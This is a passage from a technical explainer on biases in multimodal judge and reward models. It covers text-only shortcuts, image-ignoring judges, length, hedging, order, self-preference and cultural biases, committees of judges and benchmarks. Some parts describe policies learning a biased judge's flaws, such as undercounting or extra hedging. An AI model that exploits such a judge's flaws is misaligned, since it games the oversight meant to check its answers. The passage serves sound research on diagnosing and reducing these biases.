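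A test set from the same source has the same pattern, so the judge scores well on it. The pattern causes problems when the judge assesses answers from other sources, or when a policy trains on its scores. For example, a policy trained with the fruit judge would learn to undercount.

### Training and testing without the image

The simplest check is to remove the images and see how much accuracy is left. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025, not the group that made POPE) did this with three sets of preference pairs. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V labelled the answers to about 79,000 training questions. POVID has about 16,000 training pairs, each with a standard answer and a version with injected errors. RLHF-V has about 5,300 training pairs, which come from the human corrections described earlier. The researchers turned InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, into a reward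 model with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept all test images out of training.

The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

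A reward model that never received an image did almost as well as one that always did. The last row is more worrying because it shows that an ordinary reward model, trained with images, lost only 2.8 points on average when the images were removed.

A text-only model can apparently tell the corrected answer from the original about 85% of the time (RLHF-V column), so a judge may be able to ignore the image even when the two answers are nearly identical. Minimal edits leave only a few words that differ, but those words may themselves be predictable.

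Shortcuts that work on one dataset often fail on another. The results below are for the ordinary reward models, trained and tested with images, on all three test sets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. Training on VLFeedback transfers best, and the amount of data does not explain why. A reward model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on the full set.

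The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on POVID but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V. Length may be one reason. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a model that favored short answers would be wrong on most RLHF-V pairs. But length does not fully explain the results, because the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in each test set.

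They found a subtler pattern in POVID's injected errors, which often add description unrelated to the question. For a question about the number of apples, the false answer might also mention the lighting. A reward model can then learn to penalize irrelevant description. In one example, small changes to the wording of both answers made the text-only model and the ordinary one prefer the wrong answer.

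To estimate how far ordinary reward models depend on such patterns, the researchers split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that the text-only model gets right and those it gets wrong. The ordinary model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on the second group, with a range of 14.2 to 57.5. Some of that gap could have other causes, since the pairs in the second group may also be harder or have more labelling mistakes, but a judge that mainly used the image should show a much smaller gap.

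### Giving more weight to pairs that the text cannot settle

Li and colleagues argue that cleaning the data by hand is impractical, because people cannot spot every pattern that a model can learn. Their alternative trains two copies of the reward model side by side. One receives the images and the other does not. For each pair, let L be the loss of the copy with images and L_text that of the text-only copy. The weight of the pair is

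w = L_text / (L + L_text)

and the copy with images trains on w × L instead of L. The weight counts as a fixed number in each update, so the model cannot lower its loss by manipulating the weight. After training, the developer discards the text-only copy, and the finished judge costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

Suppose the copy with images gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 for three different pairs, so that L is 0.51 each time.

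| Text-only copy's probability for the right answer | L_text | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (the text gives the answer away) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 (the text is no help) | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 (the text is misleading) | 2.30 | 0.82 |

The third pair counts nine times as much as the first. Over many pairs, this shifts training towards cases in which the image matters.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the model's own dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. Cutting each image into more pieces to give the model a more detailed view helped somewhat, but going from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced the dependence on text.

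The reweighted judges were also better at picking answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, a reward model chose one, and GPT-4o scored the choice. Each cell shows the result for the ordinary reward model first, then the reweighted one. MM-Vet, like LLaVA-Bench, tests general ability.

| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
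| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

Reweighting does better in all nine comparisons, but its gain on hallucination is sizeable only for POVID, the dataset with the strongest shortcut. Filtering with the ordinary RLHF-V judge lowered the MM-Vet score below that of unfiltered answers, so a judge that looks accurate on its own test set can still make results worse.

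The weight depends on how the two losses compare, so if both copies relied equally on the same shortcut, every weight would be 0.5 and reweighting would have no effect. Reweighting also cannot supply examples that the data lack. A trained text-only model gets only about one in 200 POVID test pairs wrong, so there are few pairs to emphasise.

### Text-only entrants in SHROOM-Visions

Some teams in the SHROOM-Visions competition did not use the images. Vázquez and colleagues list L1cache and USP as text-only systems, both built on XLM-RoBERTa, a text model from 2019. A third team, HalluciNauts, used only the answer and entered only in English. The table compares the three teams' English scores on the competition's main correlation measure with those of two leading systems that used the images.

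| Entrant | Used the image | Random answers | Preselected answers | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | Yes | 0.492 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Yes | 0.440 | 0.474 | 0.684 |
| L1cache | No | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.297 |
| USP | No | 0.338 | 0.327 | 0.373 |
| HalluciNauts | No | 0.318 | 0.281 | 0.285 |
| Baseline that marks nothing | No | 0.296 | 0.162 | 0.013 |

L1cache came fifth on the random answers, almost level with the committee of Ehsan and colleagues, and 21st on the human-written ones. The baseline complicates the conclusion that errors can be detected from the text in models' answers but not in people's. As with IoU, L1cache's lead over the baseline was smaller on the random answers (0.14) than on the human-written ones (0.28). These leads were 71% and 45% of TÜRKSAT's, respectively. USP's share was smaller on the random answers (21%) than on the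 human-written ones (57%).

This may be because L1cache, unlike the other system, has a separate step that decides whether an answer is clean. That step helps mainly on the random answers, since almost none of the human-written ones are clean. Much of L1cache's success may therefore come from recognising clean answers by their wording, perhaps because clean answers are more cautious or make fewer claims.

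The text also helps to locate errors. Numbers and colours are more likely to be wrong than phrases like "the image shows", and the correlation measure rewards a detector for giving riskier words higher probabilities of error. This could be why even HalluciNauts, which used neither the question nor the image, scored far above the baseline on human-written answers. However, a system apparently needs the image to reach 0.6. The leading teams also used newer and larger models, which may explain part of the gap between them and HalluciNauts, so the comparison does not isolate the image's contribution.

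Using the image did not guarantee a good result either. Four English entrants that had the images (DSR, SIT, CPS Lab and Scalar_Nitk) scored lower overall than both L1cache and USP.

In a more controlled test, Kulakov and colleagues gave one trained detector the right image, the image from a different answer, or no image. These are its IoU scores on development data.

| Language | Baseline that marks nothing | Right image | Wrong image | No image |
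|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.210 | 0.381 | 0.211 | 0.271 |
| French | 0.297 | 0.450 | 0.224 | 0.347 |
| Italian | 0.289 | 0.416 | 0.299 | 0.366 |
| Chinese | 0.355 | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0.398 |

When given the wrong image, the detector flagged almost every answer in all languages except Italian. This is scored as a failure because the labels still refer to the original image, but a good detector should do roughly this, since most of each answer is false of the new image. The result is strong evidence that the detector compares the answer with the image.

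When tested without images, the detector kept about a third of its lead over the baseline in three languages and 61% in Italian. These figures probably understate how much the text reveals, because the detector was trained with images, and one trained without them could have learned to make fuller use of the text. Kulakov and colleagues did not train such a version, so their experiment has no equivalent of the two rows in Li and colleagues' comparison where training used no images.

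A judge can sometimes reasonably rely on text patterns. If models often miscount, the judge has reason to doubt the counts in their outputs, especially when the image is blurred. But it should accept a claim that the image clearly supports, and it should not depend on error patterns that the next model may not share.

### MM-JudgeBias: changing the question or the image

General models prompted to act as judges have not learned shortcuts from a judge's training data, but they can also ignore the image. The Decoder reports on a study in which four leading models of 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks after the researchers removed the images. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions account for some of this. The rest must come from general knowledge and clues in the questions, and a judge could use both to approve an answer without checking it against the image.

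*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) directly tests whether judges ignore the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote difficult questions about images from 29 existing benchmarks, and people filtered and revised the questions so that answering required the image. Three other models wrote the answers. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, once with the original inputs and once after a controlled change to the question, the image or both, with the answer left as it is. There are 1,804 samples and nine kinds of change.

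Five of the changes remove or replace something essential, so the score should fall. If y is the original score and y′ the new one, bias-deviation is the average of

max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1)

over all samples with y above 1. A fall from 9 to 3 gives 6/8, or 0.75, and a fall to 1 gives the maximum of 1. The other four changes should make no difference. For these, bias-conformity is the average of

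1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

so a change from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8, or 0.88. Higher is better on both measures.

| Bias type | Change | Score should | Average over the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominance | A black image replaces the original | Fall | 0.287 |
| Image-dominance | The question is empty | Fall | 0.317 |
| Response-dominance | Black image and empty question | Fall | 0.547 |
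| Instruction-misalignment | An unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 |
| Image-misalignment | An unrelated image | Fall | 0.516 |
| Detail-description | A caption of the image follows the question | Stay | 0.856 |
| Unnecessary-image | An unrelated image accompanies a text-only question | Stay | 0.905 |
| Visual-transformation | The image looks different but shows the same things | Stay | 0.835 |
| Texture-insertion | Words from the question appear on the image | Stay | 0.874 |

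The fourth and fifth rows are the most informative. A judge can detect an unrelated question from the text alone, by comparing it with the answer, and nearly all the judges did. A judge has to look at an image to detect that it is unrelated, and the average score on that test was about half as high. The score for a black image was even lower. Two scores drawn at random from 1 to 10 would give an average deviation of 0.30, slightly higher than the judges' result.

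Random scores would reach 0.53 on conformity, so the conformity figures are less impressive than they look. A program that gave every answer a 7 would get a perfect 1 on the four conformity tests and 0 on the five deviation tests, averaging 0.44 overall. The weakest of the 26 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 0.54.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question | Average of all nine |
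|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without reasoning | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.616 |

A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will use the image when judging. GPT-5.1, a strong reasoning model in 2025, did worse than an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its deviation was only 0.200 even when both the question and the image were removed. Training a model as a judge does not fix the problem. LLaVA-Critic was trained this way and still has it, and its 72-billion-parameter version averaged lower than its 7-billion-parameter one (0.628 against 0.647). Reasoning before the verdict usually helped, although Qwen3-VL-8B did better without it. The newest models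 tested date from late 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

A judge might give a high score to an answer about a black image only because the prompt demands a number. To test this, Lee and colleagues let three judges reply that an answer could not be assessed. The judges did so for 7% to 26% of the samples, and the averages for the remaining samples were slightly lower than before. Forcing a score therefore does not fully explain the bias. The lower averages do not mean that the option made the judges worse, because they exclude samples that the judges handled sensibly.

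Changing the prompt helped a little. Telling the judge to inspect the question, image and answer separately before scoring raised the average from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA-Critic-7B's average barely changed, and a simpler reminder to check all three inputs lowered it to 0.600.

These tests identify judges that ignore the image entirely, but they don't show whether a judge checks details. A judge can detect that an image is black or shows a different subject and still be unable to count apples.

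### The same sentence with two images

Paired images, like those in the near-misses described earlier, provide a finer test and remove text-only shortcuts from training data. The developer takes a photograph of three apples, finds or makes a matching image with five, and pairs each image with both the sentence for three apples and the sentence for five.

| | "There are three apples" | "There are five apples" |
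|---|---|---|
| Image with three apples | True | False |
| Image with five apples | False | True |

When each sentence appears in two rows with opposite labels, a judge without the image must give it the same verdict in both. The judge is therefore right exactly half the time, whatever patterns it has learned about length, style or numbers.

The same holds for preference pairs. With the first image, "three" is the better answer, and with the second, "five" is. Let g be the reward of "three" minus the reward of "five". A text-only reward model has the same g for both images, so its average Bradley-Terry loss is

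[−log σ(g) − log σ(−g)] / 2

For a model that ignores the image, the average loss is lowest at g = 0, where it equals 0.69, the loss for guessing. If such a model preferred smaller numbers and g were 1.5, the losses would be 0.20 and 1.70, averaging 0.95. Training therefore removes this preference. Only a model that uses the image can give g a different sign for each picture and get an average loss below 0.69.

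All four combinations are necessary. Suppose an image editor added two apples to the original photograph, and the developer kept only the sentence "There are five apples". The edited image would always be labelled "true", so a judge could learn to recognise the editor's traces, such as unnaturally smooth skin or shadows that fall the wrong way. With all four combinations, each image also has one true and one false sentence, so the image alone does not predict the label.

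Even the full grid can be solved without counting if a model edited both the sentence and the image. The true combinations are then the original sentence with the original image, and the edited sentence with the edited image. A judge that recognises both kinds of edit can score 100% by answering "true" whenever both are originals or both are edited. To prevent this, the developer can use two real photographs, or start from a picture of four apples and have the same editor produce both versions. Both sentences should also come from the same writer.

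Real photographs carry no editing traces, but any two of them differ in many ways. This matters little for a short sentence. With a long description, the verdict depends only on the number of apples if every other claim is true of both images, and two separate photographs rarely match that closely. Editing can keep the rest of the scene fixed, but an image editor asked for five apples may draw six or blur the price tag, so people need to check the results.

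Some hallucinated sentences cannot be paired with a second image that makes them true. For example, no ordinary photograph of apples would confirm that they came from a local orchard. Pairing works best for objects, counts, colours, positions and written text. It also makes true and false versions equally common, which they are not in everyday use. A judge trained only on such data might treat a three-legged cat as no less likely than a four-legged one, and would need some ordinary answers to set its threshold.

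Paired images remove shortcuts only from the paired part of the data. If pairs make up a fifth of a training set, and a text-only model is right 50% of the time on them and 90% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 82%, so a judge could still score well by ignoring the image. Developers should therefore train a text-only model on the complete mixture and test it on held-out images, keeping both halves of each pair on the same side of the split. If only one half were in the training data, the model would learn the wrong verdict for the other half. Its test score could then fall below 50% and hide a shortcut elsewhere in the data.

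## Length, order, authorship and other biases

Paired images make it harder for a judge to succeed on the text alone, but a judge that uses the image can still be biased towards long answers, the answer that comes first in the prompt, or text from its own model family.

### Length

A longer answer usually contains more true statements and more false ones, so its rank depends on how the judge adds them up. For the image of three red apples on a table with a tag that reads "£2 each", a short answer might be "There are five apples." and a long one "Three red apples lie on a table next to a banana. A tag reads £3 each." The short answer makes two claims (there are apples, and there are five of them), and the long one makes seven.

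| Way of scoring | Short answer | Long answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer: any false claim? | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Whole answer: number of false claims | 1 | 2 | Short |
| Per claim: share that is false | 1/2 = 50% | 2/7 = 29% | Long |
| True claims minus false ones | 0 | 3 | Long |

Scores for whole answers penalise length even when per-claim accuracy is constant. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with four claims has a 19% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty claims has a 64% chance.

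Length bias enters the training data when length happens to predict the label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this explanation for text-only reward models. For example, if annotators like detail, the preferred answers will tend to be longer, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

To measure length bias, developers can split the test pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter, then compare the judge's accuracy on the two groups. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that always choosing the longer answer would score 100% on the first group. The same rule would score 0% on the second.

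Vision-language models also tend to favor longer options in multiple-choice questions, a task close to comparing answers. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), accuracy fell by between 2% and 38% when the correct option was shorter than the others and rose by between 1% and 70% when it was longer. Blurring the images made the bias stronger, so models seem to rely more on length when they can make out less of the image.

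Developers can stop length from predicting the label by matching each pair in which the preferred answer is, say, ten words longer with one in which it is ten words shorter. More simply, RLAIF-V balanced only the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some text-only reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

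The other remedy is to score each claim separately. The judge's developer can then see where the points come from, but still needs a rule for weighing true claims against false ones in the total, as the table illustrates.

### Hedged wording

Judges can also reward cautious phrasing, much as the M-HalDetect judge overrated opinions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces this bias from the judge to the policy. The researchers took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", but kept the underlying claims. All three judges scored the altered answers higher and flagged hallucinations in them less often.

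The same preference for hedging appears in VLFeedback, whose labels come from a model. Its preferred answers contain 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

The first experiment changed hedges and openings together, so it cannot separate their effects. A judge can also reasonably score a hedged error slightly higher, because the model has claimed less. The problem arises when the judge overlooks the error. Training data can counter this by including plain and hedged versions of every claim, true or false, so that hedging does not predict the label.

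### Order

A judge model that compares two answers in one prompt may prefer a different answer when their order is swapped. It can learn this bias from training pairs in which the better answer comes first more often than second. It may also get this bias from its underlying language model, since attention in these models tends to favour earlier text.

How much position bias a judge appears to have depends on the measure. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and the better answer comes first in half of the pairs. The judge is right 50% of the time, both in the original order and after a swap. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measures position bias as the difference between these two accuracies, which is zero here. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same position both times, is 100%. Pair accuracy, which *Becoming Experienced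 Judges* (2025) uses, counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, so this judge scores 0%.

Flip rates vary widely. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on the visual quality of videos, reports that UniRM, a general multimodal reward model, flipped on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four text-only judges flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose a winner.

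A reward model that scores each answer in a separate prompt has no order bias. For judges that compare answers, the developer can train on every pair in both orders, so that favouring one position gives no advantage. Kumar and colleagues do this when training their judge, MJ1, with reinforcement learning. For each training example, MJ1 writes 32 critiques, then rewrites each critique's evaluation and scores with the two answers swapped. The algorithm compares all 64 versions with the same group mean.

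Averaging over both orders works without retraining but doubles the cost. Let d be the judge's preference for answer A on its merits, in log-odds, and let b be the bonus for coming first. The judge's log-odds for A are

A first: d + b  
A second: d − b

and their average is d. If d is 0.5 and b is 1, the judge picks A with probability 0.82 when A comes first and 0.38 when it comes second, so the verdict flips. The average of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 for A. The bonus cancels exactly only if it is equally large in both orders.

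Showing a judge more than two candidates at once can also change which one wins. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested five open judges of generated images. Adding images that the judge itself rated below both contenders changed the winner more often than random variation did, by 22 to 31 percentage points. Averaging over presentation orders did not remove the effect for two of the judges. Comparing two images at a time in both orders and adding the log-odds made the verdicts more stable, and a model trained with this reward produced images that people preferred. If the same happens with text, best-of-n filtering should compare candidates in pairs or score them separately instead of judging them all in one list.

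### Authorship

A judge may overrate text from its own model family. One proposed reason is that a model assigns high probability to its own phrasing, and judges tend to favour probable text. Training can add to this bias. If one model labels all the examples, the judge learns that model's preferences, and if one model writes most of the preferred answers, the judge can learn to recognise that model's style.

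Self-preference is hard to measure, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. In an example from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own captions 0.80 on average, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69. This gap could come from self-preference, or from Gemini giving higher scores to every model's captions.

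Researchers had twelve models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, with and without human-written reference captions. They then adjusted the resulting scores, about 1.3 million in total, in two steps.

1. For each judge, they subtracted the judge's average and divided by its standard deviation. This removes differences in generosity.
2. For each caption writer, they did the same across the twelve judges. This removes differences in quality, as far as the judges agree on it.

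The remaining score shows whether a judge rates a writer unusually highly compared with the other judges. All twelve models had a positive score for their own captions. The highest was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B, which is close to the maximum of about 3.3 that the second step can produce with twelve judges.

These scores measure how unusual a judge's verdict is but not how many points the favouritism adds. If the other eleven judges agreed almost exactly, even a tiny bonus would produce a high value. The method also cannot detect a bias that all twelve judges share.

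The favouritism also extended to related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and overlapping training data are responsible. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to avoid this bias if it shares an origin with the policy.

Using a mix of answer writers and labellers for the training data can reduce authorship bias. Each writer should supply good and bad answers in similar proportions, or the judge can still use style to predict the label. Labellers from several model families reduce the influence of any one model's preferences, and human labels for part of the data can reveal preferences that the models share.

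### Leniency and culture

A lenient judge gives high scores too readily or marks too few errors. Training data can cause this if they contain few bad answers or if annotators missed many errors. In SHROOM-Visions, for example, Vázquez and colleagues found that the systems left more answers unmarked, on average, than the annotators did.

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied leniency and culture together in *Jury Duty*. (MM-JudgeBias, which tests whether judges ignore the image, is by a different group.) Each of the 626 items in *Jury Duty*, half American and half Chinese, pairs a generated image of food, fashion or architecture with an evaluative question. Convenience-store food, for instance, suggests low quality to many Americans but a fresh, reliable meal to many people in China. Five annotators from each country rated every item from 1 to 5.

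Raters within each group agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups agreed on which culture each image showed, so they disagreed about how to rate the images rather than about their content.

Six models from American and Chinese developers then rated the items. The table shows their average distance from each group's ratings.

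| Images | Distance from American ratings | Distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, the models' ratings seem closer to those of the Chinese annotators, but leniency explains part of this. Only 6% to 16% of the models' ratings were a 1 or a 2. On the 213 items that the Americans rated 2 or lower, the models did so at most 24% of the time. A judge that avoids low scores will be closer to whichever group gives higher ones. The developer's country made little difference, about 0.1 points.

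Telling the models to answer as an American helped somewhat, but even the strongest version of this instruction raised the share of low ratings on those 213 items to only 22% to 27%. Adding five rated examples to the prompt did not help. On Chinese images, the models gave low ratings no more often than before, and their share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.

The study had only ten annotators and used items meant to divide them. A smaller test with 30 pairs of real photographs showed the same pattern, but weaker. The results matter for labels that involve evaluation, such as helpfulness, the severity of an error, or whether an interpretation is plausible. They do not imply that factual labels, such as the number of apples in an image, depend on culture.

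A single gold label can hide disagreement between groups of annotators. Suppose American annotators give an item a 2 and Chinese annotators give it a 4. If the gold label is the average, 3, a judge that answers 3 appears perfect although it matches neither group. A judge that answers 4 appears to be off by one point, but it matches the Chinese annotators exactly and differs from the American annotators by two. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately.

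Annotators can be grouped by expertise as well as nationality. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that three text-only judges agreed with crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with experts. A dataset should therefore record each annotator's group and keep the individual labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) notes that merging the labels into one column removes the evidence that the groups differed.

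### Thresholds for each language

A detector usually returns probabilities, and its threshold determines how readily it flags errors. The best threshold can differ between languages because errors are not equally common. In the SHROOM-Visions test data, 84.5% of English answers contain a marked error (odds of 5.5), compared with 74.5% of Chinese answers (odds of 2.9). If everything else is equal, evidence that implies a 60% chance of an error in an English answer implies only about a 45% chance in a Chinese one.

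Several teams, including TÜRKSAT and USP, set separate thresholds for each language. Kulakov and colleagues tested how much this helped by applying their English thresholds to the other languages. IoU fell by 0.032 in French, 0.014 in Chinese and 0.002 in Italian, and only the French difference was clearly larger than chance. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the team had tuned the separate thresholds on the same answers it used for this comparison.

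Other settings may also need to vary with the language. The same team discarded marked spans shorter than three characters, a rule tuned on English. In Chinese, a single character can contain a whole error, and the rule lowered IoU from 0.515 to 0.500.

Different people annotated each language, so a separate threshold for each language may also adjust for how strict its annotators were, in which case new annotators would require a new threshold. A threshold also cannot correct a judge that ranks answers badly. Laskar and colleagues translated VL-RewardBench into 24 other languages and found that GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 82.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 51.9% in Kazakh to 58.7% in Greek. Both models date from 2025.

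### Committees of judges

A committee combines the verdicts of several judges, which can cancel biases that only one of them has. Koyama and colleagues built a committee by choosing judges whose weighted scores best matched human ratings, and the committee showed less favouritism than single judges.

Ehsan and colleagues use a committee of five judges and combine their error marks instead of scores. Each judge copies the answer and puts tags around the errors, giving each an error type and one of three confidence levels. A program keeps the characters that enough judges marked. For each character, it adds up the confidence of the judges that marked it and divides by five, so a mark from one judge counts for less than a mark from all five.

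The table shows IoU averaged over the four languages. The team used the development data to choose the number of votes, and results on the hidden test confirmed the choice.

| Rule | Development data | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.426 | – |
| At least one vote | 0.411 | – |
| At least two votes | 0.449 | 0.494 |
| At least three votes | 0.428 | 0.457 |
| At least four votes | 0.396 | – |

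Requiring only one vote to flag an error accepts every judge's false alarms, while requiring four misses many real errors. The best threshold depends on the labels as well as the judges. In this competition, a character counted as false if even one annotator marked it, which favours a low threshold.

Athar and colleagues combined two models differently. They kept every span marked by the larger model, raised a span's confidence from 0.33 to 0.67 if the smaller model's marks overlapped it, and discarded spans that only the smaller model had marked. The smaller model could therefore raise confidence in a span but could not add one that the larger model had missed.

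They then adjusted the confidence values so that each value occurred about as often as in the training data. This does not make individual values reliable, because assigning the same values to spans at random would match the frequencies equally well. A better method would use held-out answers to measure how often annotators agree with each kind of mark.

### When the members err together

A committee of judges helps only if its members miss different errors. For example, if five judges each find half of the errors independently, a committee that keeps every error marked by at least two of them finds 81%.

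Now suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard. Each judge finds 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, which is still half overall. The committee finds nearly all of the easy errors but only 8% of the hard ones, for a total of 54%, so the four additional judges raise recall by just 4 percentage points.

Ehsan and colleagues encountered this problem when they added probes, which read the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL models. The probes did not improve the committee because they made errors very similar to those of its existing members. The team also expects to miss long, fluent hallucinations that fewer than two judges detect. *SpanCalib-VLM* (2026), which combines a token classifier with a vision-language model, has the same limit because it cannot recover a span that both miss.

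Committee members, like labellers, should therefore be as different as possible. Before adding a judge, a developer can test it on human-labelled answers and count how many errors it catches that the committee missed. A judge that catches some of these can be more useful than a more accurate one that repeats the committee's verdicts. Training a smaller judge to imitate the committee saves compute, but that judge also learns the mistakes the members share.

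## How to test a judge

Developers compare judges by their scores on shared benchmarks. For judges of whole answers, the score is usually the share of preference pairs in which the judge picks the better answer. For detectors, the score measures how closely their marks match people's marks.

### Benchmarks made of preference pairs

VL-RewardBench (2024) has three parts: hallucination, reasoning and general questions. The percentages Chen and colleagues report for VL-MDR and its rivals are consistent with 749 hallucination pairs, 317 reasoning pairs and 181 general pairs, so hallucination makes up 60% of the overall score.

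The benchmark uses pairs from existing preference datasets that small vision-language models judged wrongly, and people then checked the labels. This selection explains why Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from that year, scored only 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It is probably much more accurate on ordinary pairs.

Choosing pairs where small models disagree with the label also picks out mislabelled pairs, so the human check is essential. Suppose 300 of 10,000 pairs are mislabelled, and the models disagree with 60% of those labels but only 5% of the correct ones. The selection then contains 180 mislabelled pairs and 485 correctly labelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 27%.

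The table shows accuracy in percent, as Chen and colleagues list it. The macro average gives each part equal weight.

| Judge | Year | Hallucination | Reasoning | General | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 49.1 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 2025 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 80.1 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
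| Skywork-VL-Reward | 2025 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 2025 | 72.5 | 65.6 | 77.4 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| VL-MDR | 2026 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

IXC-2.5-Reward is the best of these judges on general questions and the worst on hallucination, so a developer who wants to detect hallucinations should compare judges on their hallucination scores alone. The ranking also depends on which average is used. Skywork-VL-Reward scores higher than UnifiedReward-Think overall but lower on the macro average.

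In 2025, R1-Reward scored 85.7% on the hallucination pairs, higher than any model in the table, but its training data overlap with the benchmark's sources. VL-MDR's training data, which include RLAIF-V, overlap with them too. The general-purpose models in the table are now outdated, and current frontier models would probably score higher. GPT-5 already exceeded 80% overall in 2025.

Multimodal RewardBench (2025) contains about 5,200 expert-labeled pairs. It covers correctness, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other qualities, but has no separate hallucination section.

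Its successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, also appeared in 2025. It has four parts of 1,000 pairs each, and only the reasoning part is close to checking answers for hallucinations. Kumar and colleagues report that the strongest general models of that year scored 70% to 76% overall and the best open ones about 64%, compared with 77.0% for MJ1 in 2026.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a model could choose the right answers from the text alone. They gave MJ1's untrained base model pairs from the benchmark's editing and reasoning parts, with either a blank image or the image from another item. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in both cases. This is a good sign for the benchmark, although a model trained on similar pairs without images might find patterns that an untrained one misses.

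### How the span measures work

SHROOM-Visions scores each answer separately and then averages. Besides IoU, Vázquez and colleagues use two correlation measures.

- The plain correlation is Spearman's rank correlation, over the characters of the answer, between the share of annotators who marked each character and the detector's probability for it.
- The correlation by error type repeats this for every type that either the annotators or the detector used, and averages the results.

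On all three measures, an answer scores 1 if both the annotators and the detector left it unmarked, and 0 if only one of them did. A detector that never marks anything therefore gets a score on each measure equal to the share of answers the annotators left unmarked. Kulakov and colleagues put this share at 0.185 on average over the four languages.

### Credit for marking nothing

If c is the share of clean answers, a detector's overall IoU is

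c × A + (1 − c) × B

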